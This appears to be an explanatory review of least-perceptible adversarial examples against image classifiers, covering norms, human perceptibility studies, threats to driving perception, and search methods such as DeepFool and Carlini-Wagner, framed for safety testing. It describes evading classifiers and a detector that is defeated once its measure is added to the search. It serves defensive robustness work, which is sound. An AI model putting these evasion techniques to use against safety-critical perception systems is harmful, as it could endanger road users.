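# Least-perceptible adversarial examples and their use in hardening safety-critical machine learning

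## What is a least-perceptible adversarial example, and why search for one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added a faint computed pattern to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although they look unchanged to a person.

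A least-perceptible adversarial example is the alteration a person would find hardest to notice among all those that produce the error. Researchers cannot search over human eyesight directly, so they look for the smallest alteration under some numerical measure of size and treat size as a proxy for visibility. Developers of automated vehicles, and of other software whose mistakes can injure people, can use the search to test how little has to change before a model goes wrong.

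Least-perceptible adversarial examples are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts more than 11,000 papers in that field from 2021 to July 2024. Its taxonomy classifies adversarial examples as "evasion", an attack on a trained model through its inputs, distinct from "poisoning", which corrupts the data or the model during training.

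### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. It then computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, it can use a single score whose sign determines the class.

A toy classifier takes two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 3a + 4b − 5. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the classifier outputs the positive class, which we assume is correct. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, here the straight line 3a + 4b = 5. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the decision changes.

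An input can have a high score and still have a small margin. Multiplying the whole formula by ten raises the score at (2, 1) to 50, but the boundary line does not move, so the input is exactly as close to it as before.

Neural networks compute their scores through many layers, and their boundaries curve through thousands of dimensions, so no simple formula gives the margin. A search can use the gradient instead. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which is a number that is large when the output is wrong and small when it is right. The gradient lists how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each parameter, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters accordingly. A search for adversarial examples keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and shifts the input to raise the loss. For the toy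 score, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so a small change in a moves the score by three times as much, and a small change in b moves it by four times as much.

### What "smallest" means

The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original. A norm is a rule that turns δ into a single size, and four norms are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the values that changed at all.
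- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

To bring the score at (2, 1) to zero, the point must move far enough for the score to fall by 5. For a linear score like this one, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest distance as the score divided by the size of the weights, here 3 and 4. How that size is measured depends on the norm. For ℓ2, it is the weights' straight-line length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the smallest perturbation has size 5/5 = 1. For ℓ∞, it is their sum, 7, which gives 5/7, or about 0.71. For ℓ1, it is the larger weight, 4, which gives 5/4 = 1.25.

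These are three different movements. Each row below is the best one under the norm named on the left, measured under all four.

| Best under | Change in a | Change in b | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | −0.60 | −0.80 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ℓ∞ | −0.71 | −0.71 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| ℓ1 | 0 | −1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the score changes most when every value moves by the full amount. An ℓ1 limit applies to the total change, so all of the change should go into b, where each unit moves the score most. The ℓ2 solution divides the change in proportion to the weights. On an image, the ℓ1 solution tends to alter a few pixels a lot, while the ℓ∞ solution tends to alter all of them slightly. No norm can determine which alteration is harder for people to spot.

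ℓ0 is the odd one out. Changing b alone is enough, so the ℓ0 minimum is 1, but changing a alone by −5/3 also scores 1, and so would changing it by a thousand. An ℓ0 limit by itself does not restrict how glaring the changed pixels are.

Real classifiers add two complications. First, pixel values have a legal range, and a perturbation must keep the input inside it. If a and b could not go below zero, the ℓ1 solution in the table would be illegal, because it takes b to −0.25. The smallest legal change would lower b to 0 and a by 1/3, for a larger total of about 1.33. Second, when there are more than two classes, there is a boundary with every rival class, and the nearest one need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that, for linear scores, the distance to each boundary is the gap between the two scores divided by how fast a change in the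 input can close it.

### Harm against concealment

Deliberate evasion of classifiers predates the current generation of neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. As in the toy example, the attacker finds the inputs with the largest weights, here words, and changes those first.

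In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion succeeded on just 0.025% of the malicious files when the classifier was non-linear. This seemed to confirm a common hope that non-linear classifiers would be more robust than linear ones. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was too weak to work against anything but linear classifiers. Their own group responded by developing a gradient-based attack.

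That answer comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They fixed a maximum distance from the original file and searched within it for the version with the lowest "malicious" score. They argued against stopping as soon as the score crossed zero, because a defender can undo that attack by moving the threshold slightly. In the toy example, if the designer lowers the cut-off from 0 to −1, a point with a score of −0.01 is classified correctly again, while a point with a score of −5 is still misclassified.

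In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues were studying what image networks had learned, not how to attack them. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected visible changes to the background or the objects. Across 64 AlexNet examples, the typical change per pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

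*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two groups' problems as parts of a single search, which aims to make the model's error as bad as possible and the perturbation δ as small as possible. A minimum-norm search, like that of Szegedy's group, minimises the perturbation and accepts any error that meets a set condition. A fixed-budget search, like that of Biggio's group, maximises the error and accepts any perturbation up to a set size, the budget ε.

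The aims of maximizing harm and minimizing perceptibility conflict. In the toy example, each unit of ℓ2 size lowers the score by 5, so a perturbation of size 1 brings the score to 0 and one of size 2 brings it to −5, as far below zero as it started above. Pushing the score to −5 instead of 0 doubles the required size from 1 to 2 in ℓ2, from 5/7 to 10/7 in ℓ∞, and from 1.25 to 2.5 in ℓ1, while the ℓ0 count stays at 1. In a neural network, the effect of each unit of size varies across the input space, but a more damaging error still generally takes a more visible change. "The most harmful and least perceptible perturbation" is therefore not well defined until someone fixes the harm, fixes the size, or decides how to weigh one against the other.

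Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They argue that an attacker who can make a larger change will do so, so a security test should look for the most confident error within the limit on perturbation size. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, add that a machine cannot distinguish a small perturbation from a large one, so both are equally serious for security. This seems right as a description of attackers. Biggio and Roli also object that minimal perturbations only support statements about the average case, but that is true only if the tester reports an average, because the smallest distances for individual inputs contain much more information than their mean.

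*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use least-perceptible adversarial examples to measure robustness. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under any perturbation up to that size. This equals the share whose smallest harmful perturbation, or margin, is larger than ε. Suppose a model gets one of four unaltered test inputs wrong, and the other three have margins of 0.5, 1 and 2. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, is 75%. Its robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.75 and 25% at 1.5. The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget search yields one point of the curve per run, whereas one minimum-norm search per input yields the whole curve. The whole curve is useful because two models' curves can cross, so the better model at one budget can be the worse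 one at another.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In two dimensions, a change of 1 to an input at (2, 1) is easy to notice. An image has so many values that a small change to each can add up to a large change in the model's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show this for a linear score in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the weights have average magnitude m, and each of n values moves by ε in the direction that pushes the score toward an error, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is still ε, however large n is.

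A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 8/255, about 3% of its range, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the weights are all of similar size, each value contributes only a small fraction of that shift.

Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Szegedy and colleagues found the same gap when they tested a small network on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, a person could hardly read the digits, yet the classifier tested still got about half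 of them right. Measuring accuracy on test images with added random noise therefore reveals little about the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear scores. Their evidence was that a single step based on the linear formula works well. A change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate of a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and caused an error rate of 89.4% in a deeper network on all ten digits. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct check of the linearity assumption. If a network were linear around an input, the input and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear piece of the network's function. They lay in different pieces, and the function bent more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one.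 So the adding-up argument is exact for linear scores and useful for choosing how to change a deep network's input, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of why deep networks fail.

### What the attacker knows and may do

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the model should be robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and points out that without one, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A complete threat model can be as short as "the attacker knows everything about the model, may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and wants any wrong label."

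Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, an attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full scores or only the final label. NIST calls everything in between gray-box, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its parameters.

Defenders usually test against white-box attackers, who have full access to the model, even though few real attackers would. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Keeping a model secret also offers limited protection, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. When Szegedy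 and colleagues tested the examples made for each of six digit-classifying models on the other five, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. An attacker without access to a model can therefore build a substitute and search for adversarial examples on it, which may also work on the target.

### What counts as harm in a driving system

So far "harm" has meant a wrong label, but the adverse outcome differs between components of a vehicle's software. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on most of the perception chain: traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation, trajectory prediction, the processing of LiDAR (laser range) data, and the mapping software a vehicle uses to locate itself.

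An adversarial example makes a sign classifier output a wrong label, and some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit is much worse than confusing two similar speed limits. An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, while a targeted search looks for a chosen one. A search that stops at the nearest decision boundary may well return one of the less serious errors. A safety tester may therefore want the smallest change that causes a *dangerous* confusion, which is never smaller than the smallest change that causes any confusion, and is often larger.

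An object detector outputs boxes around the objects it locates, and its worst error is usually to miss an object, such as a pedestrian or a vehicle. NIST describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

Steering and trajectory models output numbers, such as an angle or a predicted path, so they have no decision boundary, and any perturbation may shift the output slightly. An engineer must decide how many degrees, or how many metres off the true path, count as a failure before "the smallest harmful change" is defined. A fixed-budget search does not need this threshold because it looks for the largest deviation that a perturbation within ε can cause, but the engineer must then judge whether that deviation is dangerous.

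### What defenders use the search for

The most direct use is to measure the safety margin. Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An adversarial search looks for failures directly, and the margins it finds can be very small. For GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a perturbation with 0.2% of the image's ℓ2 length was enough, on average, to change the label.

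A search that finds an error at distance 1 proves only that the margin is at most 1, because the search may have missed a closer error. The measured margin is therefore always an upper limit, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, as Scionis and colleagues stress.

A developer can also add the adversarial examples found this way to the training set with their correct labels, and keep generating new ones as the model changes. This is the core of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on a small digit classifier and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with ordinary regularisation. The test used unaltered digits, so it did not measure resistance to attack.

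Finally, a strong search exposes weak defences. Some defences distort the model's gradients, so a gradient-based search fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to design attacks against it, because the failure of an off-the-shelf search is weak evidence that the defence works. The advice came from experience, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had demonstrated attacks on seven published defences. It also points out that a defence does not make a model more robust if it leaves the adversarial examples in place and only raises the time needed to find one from one second to ten.

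## How is perceptibility measured?

A search may try thousands of candidate changes per image, too many to show to people, so researchers usually use a norm of the change as a proxy for visibility during the search. If they test visibility on people at all, they do so afterwards.

### Where norms go wrong

Norms are quick to compute and work well with gradients and mathematical proofs. A small enough norm also means the change is invisible. If no value in an image moves by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, hardly anyone can see the difference. But a change with a large norm can be invisible too. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel alters almost every value, some of them a lot, yet the picture looks the same.

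Two changes with equal norms can also look very different. A common ℓ∞ budget in published tests is 8/255. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by that amount adds a faint grain to the whole picture and gives an ℓ2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white adds a white dot and moves three values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73. The ℓ∞ norm separates these two changes, but it ignores how many values moved. The conversion between norms also depends on the size of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 size of about 12.2.

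Human judgments confirm that attacks with the same budget can differ in visibility. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that read both images and text, ten participants each viewed 40 altered images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The images came equally from four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick exactly 20, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates.

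Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, argue that norms only "accidentally" lead to changes that are hard to see. They compared a standard attack, which spreads its changes evenly, with a version that confines them to visually busy parts of the picture. The confined attack has to change the pixels it alters by more. Even so, 35 participants who saw altered images next to the originals called the pair identical much more often for the confined attack.

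### What the eye misses

Busy texture helps hide a change, and it is one of several factors that affect how easily a change is seen. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also lists the brightness of the surroundings, the colour channel, and the Weber–Fechner law, under which perceived strength grows with the logarithm of physical strength.

A just-noticeable-difference model turns the effect of brightness into a threshold below which the eye registers nothing. Liu and colleagues use a standard one from image coding. Let L be the highest brightness among a pixel and its eight neighbours, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The threshold T, in grey levels, is:

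- T = 17 × (1 − √(L/127)) + 3, if L is at most 127
- T = 3 × (L − 127)/128 + 3, if L is higher

For a dark patch with L = 16, √(16/127) is about 0.355, so T is 17 × 0.645 + 3, or about 14 grey levels. For a mid-grey patch with L = 127, the first term is zero and T is 3. For pure white, T is 6. A change of 8 levels, the common budget, is below the threshold in the dark patch but well over twice the threshold in the mid-grey one. Setting T = 8 in the formula gives L of about 63, so an 8-level change exceeds the threshold wherever L is higher than that. A change of 1 or 2 levels is below the threshold everywhere.

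This threshold does not account for texture or colour. For texture, Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation of the values in a three-by-three window, and give a change less weight where that deviation is high. For colour, they rely on people being most sensitive to green, then red, then blue. The usual weights for converting colour to grey are 0.587 for green, 0.299 for red and 0.114 for blue, so changing green alone by 8 levels shifts the grey value by 4.7, while the same change in blue shifts it by 0.9.

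They then combined all four factors into one score and built an attack that minimises it. Sixty participants had five seconds to rate how different each altered image looked from its original, from 0 to 10. In all ten image classes, the new attack got a lower average rating than two other attacks that also choose individual pixels to alter. The three attacks also search in different ways, so the ratings don't show how much the score itself helped.

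The term "just noticeable difference" has a second meaning in this literature. Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, use it for the smallest change that alters the *model's* answer, which is close to what this field otherwise calls the margin.

### Measures that compare whole images

Colour-distance measures convert each pixel to a colour space such as CIELAB, because equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equal. CIELAB has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, and is designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different. The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between the old and new colour in that space. A later standard, CIEDE2000, weights differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue separately. A search that minimises such a distance can make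 large changes in red, green and blue values where the eye is less sensitive to them, but Liu and colleagues point out that it still ignores texture.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows by their average brightness, their contrast, and how closely their values rise and fall together. It multiplies the three results in each window and averages over all windows, so identical images score 1. The formula accounts for texture masking because the same change lowers the score less on a busy patch than on a smooth one. If every value in a nearly smooth patch with a standard deviation of 2 moves up or down by 8 at random, SSIM falls to about 0.51 with the usual constants. On a busy patch with a standard deviation of 40, the same change lowers it only to 0.98. Researchers often compute SSIM on brightness alone, which misses changes of hue.

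LPIPS, introduced in 2018, compares two images using the values they produce inside a neural network. As Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi describe it in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), each layer of the network produces a list of numbers at every position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the layer's number of positions so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the lists into one vector. The LPIPS distance is the ℓ2 distance between the two images' vectors. The original version also used weights learned from human judgements, which Laidlaw and colleagues leave out.

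### Do the measures agree with people?

Laidlaw and colleagues used a method from perception research to test LPIPS against human judgements. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, and then said whether the two images were the same. The altered images came from seven kinds of attack, including recolouring and slight warping, each at three strengths. Across about 14,000 responses, the share of "different" answers for each attack correlated with its average LPIPS distance at r = 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated more strongly with these answers than the ℓ2 norm did. Participants said "different" for only 4.1% of identical pairs, so they were not just guessing.

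Later results are much less encouraging. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, studied "unrestricted" attacks, which have no norm limit on the pixels and instead make changes meant to look natural, such as painting a wall another colour. They compared human ratings of individual images with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. The best of these was a quality score called TOPIQ, but its correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. Measures that compare whole collections of images did even worse. Their combined ranking of the attacks was almost the reverse of the human one, and put the attack that people found most obvious in first place.

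The two results are compatible. The 0.94 describes averages over many images, and part of the agreement comes from distinguishing strong settings of an attack from weak ones. The 0.3 describes single images within one attack, which is a harder test. LPIPS may therefore be good enough to set comparable budgets for different kinds of attack. But neither study supports using a formula to decide which of two images a person would notice, which is necessary for finding the least perceptible example.

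A large model is not a safe substitute for people either. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read images. This cost under $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study. GPT-4o flagged 95% of the images from the most obvious attack but only 29% from the best-hidden one.

### How much do people notice?

Early studies often tested whether people could still recognize an altered image, rather than whether they noticed the alteration. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online participants looked at handwritten digits, some of them altered. They named 90% of the digits correctly when distortion was below about 14%, and 71% when it was higher. A digit covered in conspicuous specks would pass this test as long as people could still read it.

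Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested visibility directly with 330 participants. The participants first saw two labelled examples, one with an obvious alteration and one with a faint one. They then judged 50 photographs of birds, one at a time, as altered or not. Each bird appeared in five versions, unaltered and at ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but spotted a majority at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. This closely fits the threshold formula, which puts 1 and 2 levels below the threshold everywhere, 4 levels above it only in mid-tones, and 8 levels above it in all but the darker parts of a picture.

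Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255 may be too visible to count as a successful attack, and that low budgets deserve more attention. But the 80% figure does not generalize to other attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a separate test in which participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The attacks, images and instructions all differed from those in the bird survey, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the gap. Detection rates also mean little without the false alarm rate, because a viewer who calls every image altered detects 100% of the altered ones.

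Fazlija and colleagues handle false alarms by having people rate real and altered images on the same scale. Their 346 participants, after passing checks for colour vision and comprehension, each rated 50 real and 50 altered images from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). For an attack to count as imperceptible, the data had to show statistically that the average ratings of its images and of real ones were within 0.2 points of each other. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen simply because a study is small or careless. All six attacks failed the test. The least perceptible one averaged −0.52 against 0.59 for real images, a gap more than five times the limit, and the most obvious one had a gap of 2.7. However, the attacks had to fool a network that had been through adversarial training, which may have required heavier changes than their inventors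 reported.

In the same data from Fazlija and colleagues, the more visible attacks mostly fooled the network more often. The best-hidden attack succeeded in 8% of attempts and the most obvious one in 92%. The researchers nevertheless write that success and concealment do not correlate. With only six attacks, the pattern could be chance.

### Comparison, time and expertise

Human studies can rank the same attacks differently depending on whether viewers see the original image. Viewers who see it can look for any difference, while those who don't can only judge whether the altered image looks natural. If an attack turns a white wall blue, the change is obvious beside the original but may seem unremarkable without it.

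People can miss an adversarial change even when they have the original to compare. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) tested a patch attack, which alters only one region of the image, in this case a square covering 14% of it. The method does not cap the change to each pixel, but it chooses the patch's position and colours to suit human vision. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. Each looked at 20 side-by-side pairs and could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right one, both or neither. They identified only 4.2% of the new patches, but 94.5% of patches from a standard attack, even though that attack had an ℓ∞ cap of 16/255. Blind guessing among the four answers would have scored 25%, so the participants must have mostly believed that both images in the pairs with new patches were clean.

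More viewing time does not help people detect a change that is small enough. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 online participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether two images were identical. With the smallest changes, which the researchers had designed to disturb neurons in a part of the brain that recognises objects, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

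*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment in which people glimpsed an image and had to choose between two wrong labels. They leaned towards the attack's target label, but the bias was statistically significant only when they answered quickly. Changes made to fool a network can therefore also sway a hurried person, so whether a human would label an image correctly depends partly on viewing time.

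Expertise probably matters as well. Göpfert and colleagues observe that people quickly learn to recognise the patterns typical of an attack on a given network after seeing a number of examples. No study described here varied expertise while keeping the images the same, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suspicion also affects people's responses. In the SCOOTER experiments with the two best-hidden attacks, participants took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19 and rated even the *real* images as less real.

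### What a driver or a safety monitor would see

A driver in an automated car sees the road, not the camera's data, so an attacker who alters the data between the camera and the model can make a perturbation of any size without the driver seeing anything unusual. A driver can see an altered road sign, but only for a few seconds, from a changing distance, with no clean sign beside it, and perhaps while looking elsewhere. The studies above used still pictures on screens and mostly told people to look for alterations, so they probably overstate what a driver would notice.

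A remote operator, or an engineer reviewing recordings, sees the camera's images but has no clean originals to compare them with. The designs of Redgrave and Czajka and of Fazlija and colleagues come closest to this situation. Redgrave and Czajka's argument that faint changes are the greater risk applies here, since an operator could catch the conspicuous ones. The argument is weak for a vehicle where nobody checks the images.

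A software monitor receives the exact pixel values, so its input includes even a change of 1/255 that no eye can see. Whether the monitor reacts depends on what it computes, so the visibility of a change to humans does not predict the monitor's reaction.

### When the image changes and the answer does not

Models can also be far less sensitive than people. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large, obvious perturbations that leave a person unable to tell what the picture shows but don't change the model's correct answer. The search takes gradient steps that keep the loss on the correct label low, and after each step it pushes the image out to at least a set ℓ2 distance from the original. An ordinary attack instead keeps the image within a maximum distance.

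On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the network still classified the images correctly, with almost complete confidence, under perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of 16, about nine times the 1.74 computed earlier. Borji then asked five people to name the objects or answer "cannot tell", and included random noise of the same ℓ2 size for comparison.

| ℓ2 size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
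|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, adversarial change | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| Model correct, adversarial change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The five participants gave 260 judgements, of which only 12 concern the adversarial images at size 16. The 95% interval for the 8% figure runs from 0 to 25%. Even the upper end is far below the model's 100%, so the gap is real for these people and pictures, but five people are too few to establish how large it is in general. The differences between the first two rows are within the margin of error, so the data do not show whether the adversarial changes confuse people more or less than noise of equal size.

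For that comparison, Borji uses other networks in place of people. At size 8, a second network recognised 64% of the adversarial images and 15% of the noisy ones, which suggests that the adversarial changes preserve more of the picture. At the same size, the people recognised 37% of the adversarial images and 44% of the noisy ones. The sample is small, but it gives a reason to doubt that the second network is a good substitute for human viewers.

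The computational results matter more for a safety monitor. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of these images. A detector that measures unusual internal features in the network flagged all of them, but it flagged none after Borji added that measurement to the search. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary small perturbations was just as susceptible as a network without adversarial training. High confidence is therefore no evidence that a camera image still contains anything a person could read. However, Borji's images come from a deliberate search, so they do not show that fog or a dirty lens would have the same effect.

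## How does a search find the smallest harmful change?

For a linear score, one division gives the distance to the nearest error. No such formula exists for a neural network, so a search proceeds in steps. It changes the input a little, runs the model again, and uses the new scores and gradients to choose the next change.

Each step of the search must work toward a wrong label while keeping the perturbation small. The label is harder to work with because a tiny change to an image usually leaves it the same, so it can't be used alone to choose which direction to try. Most searches therefore track the scores the model uses to choose the label. A common choice is the correct class's "lead", which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The lead is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. In a two-class toy model with a single score, that score is the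 lead.

### Repeated linear approximation

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the model as linear around the current point, jumps to where that linear version would have its boundary, and repeats. For two classes and the ℓ2 norm:

```
x = original input
while the label at x is still correct:
    g = gradient of the score at x
    x = x − score(x) × g / (length of g)²
multiply the total change by 1.02
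```

One example is the score a² + b² − 4, which is positive outside a circle of radius 2 and has gradient (2a, 2b). From the starting point (3, 0), the nearest boundary point is (2, 0), at distance 1.

- At (3, 0) the score is 5 and the gradient is (6, 0), so a falls by 5/6, to 2.167.
- There the score is 0.694 and the gradient is (4.333, 0), so a falls by 0.160, to 2.006.
- One more step takes a to about 2.000.

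The total change is about 1, which is correct, but each step lands slightly outside the circle, so the label never changes. The final multiplication by 1.02 increases the change from 1 to 1.02, which moves the point to (1.98, 0), just inside the circle.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class, steps towards the closest, and estimates again. Every step requires one gradient per class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose usual version has 1,000 classes.

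DeepFool can miss the smallest change when the boundary is curved. For example, the score a − b² is positive inside a parabola that opens to the right. At the starting point (2, 0), the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0), so DeepFool lowers a by 2 and reaches the boundary at (0, 0) in one step, a distance of 2. The nearest boundary points, (1.5, 1.22) and (1.5, −1.22), are only 1.32 away. DeepFool misses them because it follows the gradient from the starting point and stops at the first error, without checking whether the boundary is closer elsewhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, although they believe its results are good approximations.

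A later method, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), keeps the linear approximation but adds a pull back towards the original input. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) notes that FAB, unlike DeepFool, also accounts for the legal range of pixel values when computing each step.

### Adding a penalty for the wrong outcome

Szegedy's group had already used another approach in 2013, which was to merge the two demands into one number and minimise that. The best-known version comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its untargeted form, it minimises

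‖δ‖² + c × max(lead, 0)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and c is a weight. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the model is wrong.

The linear toy score 3a + 4b − 5 shows how the weight c affects the search. Starting from (2, 1), a perturbation of ℓ2 size t in the direction that lowers the score fastest leaves a score of 5 − 5t. The search therefore minimises t² + c(5 − 5t), which is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the search stops at a perturbation of 0.5, where the score is still 2.5 and the label is still correct. It reaches the boundary, at t = 1, only when c is at least 0.4.

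A larger c does no harm in the toy example, but it often does in a neural network, because the first steps then depend almost entirely on the lead rather than the size of the perturbation, and the search can end up at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole minimisation for each value they try. In 70% of cases on handwritten digits, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

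No single value of c suits all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the method on handwritten digits in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Searching over c makes the method slow. With nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, their attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs took over 35 hours.

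The form of the penalty also affects how small a change the search finds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the best led to perturbations about a third the size of the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did badly because it depends on the model's probabilities, which hardly change near the original image, where the model is almost certain. In their measurements, the average gradient of this loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. The lead changes at a much steadier rate than cross-entropy does.

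Carlini and Wagner also had to keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. They write the value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w, so the search can adjust w freely. Image files further restrict each value to one of 256 levels. Rounding to those levels can undo a very small perturbation. When it does, they change one pixel at a time until the model misclassifies the image again.

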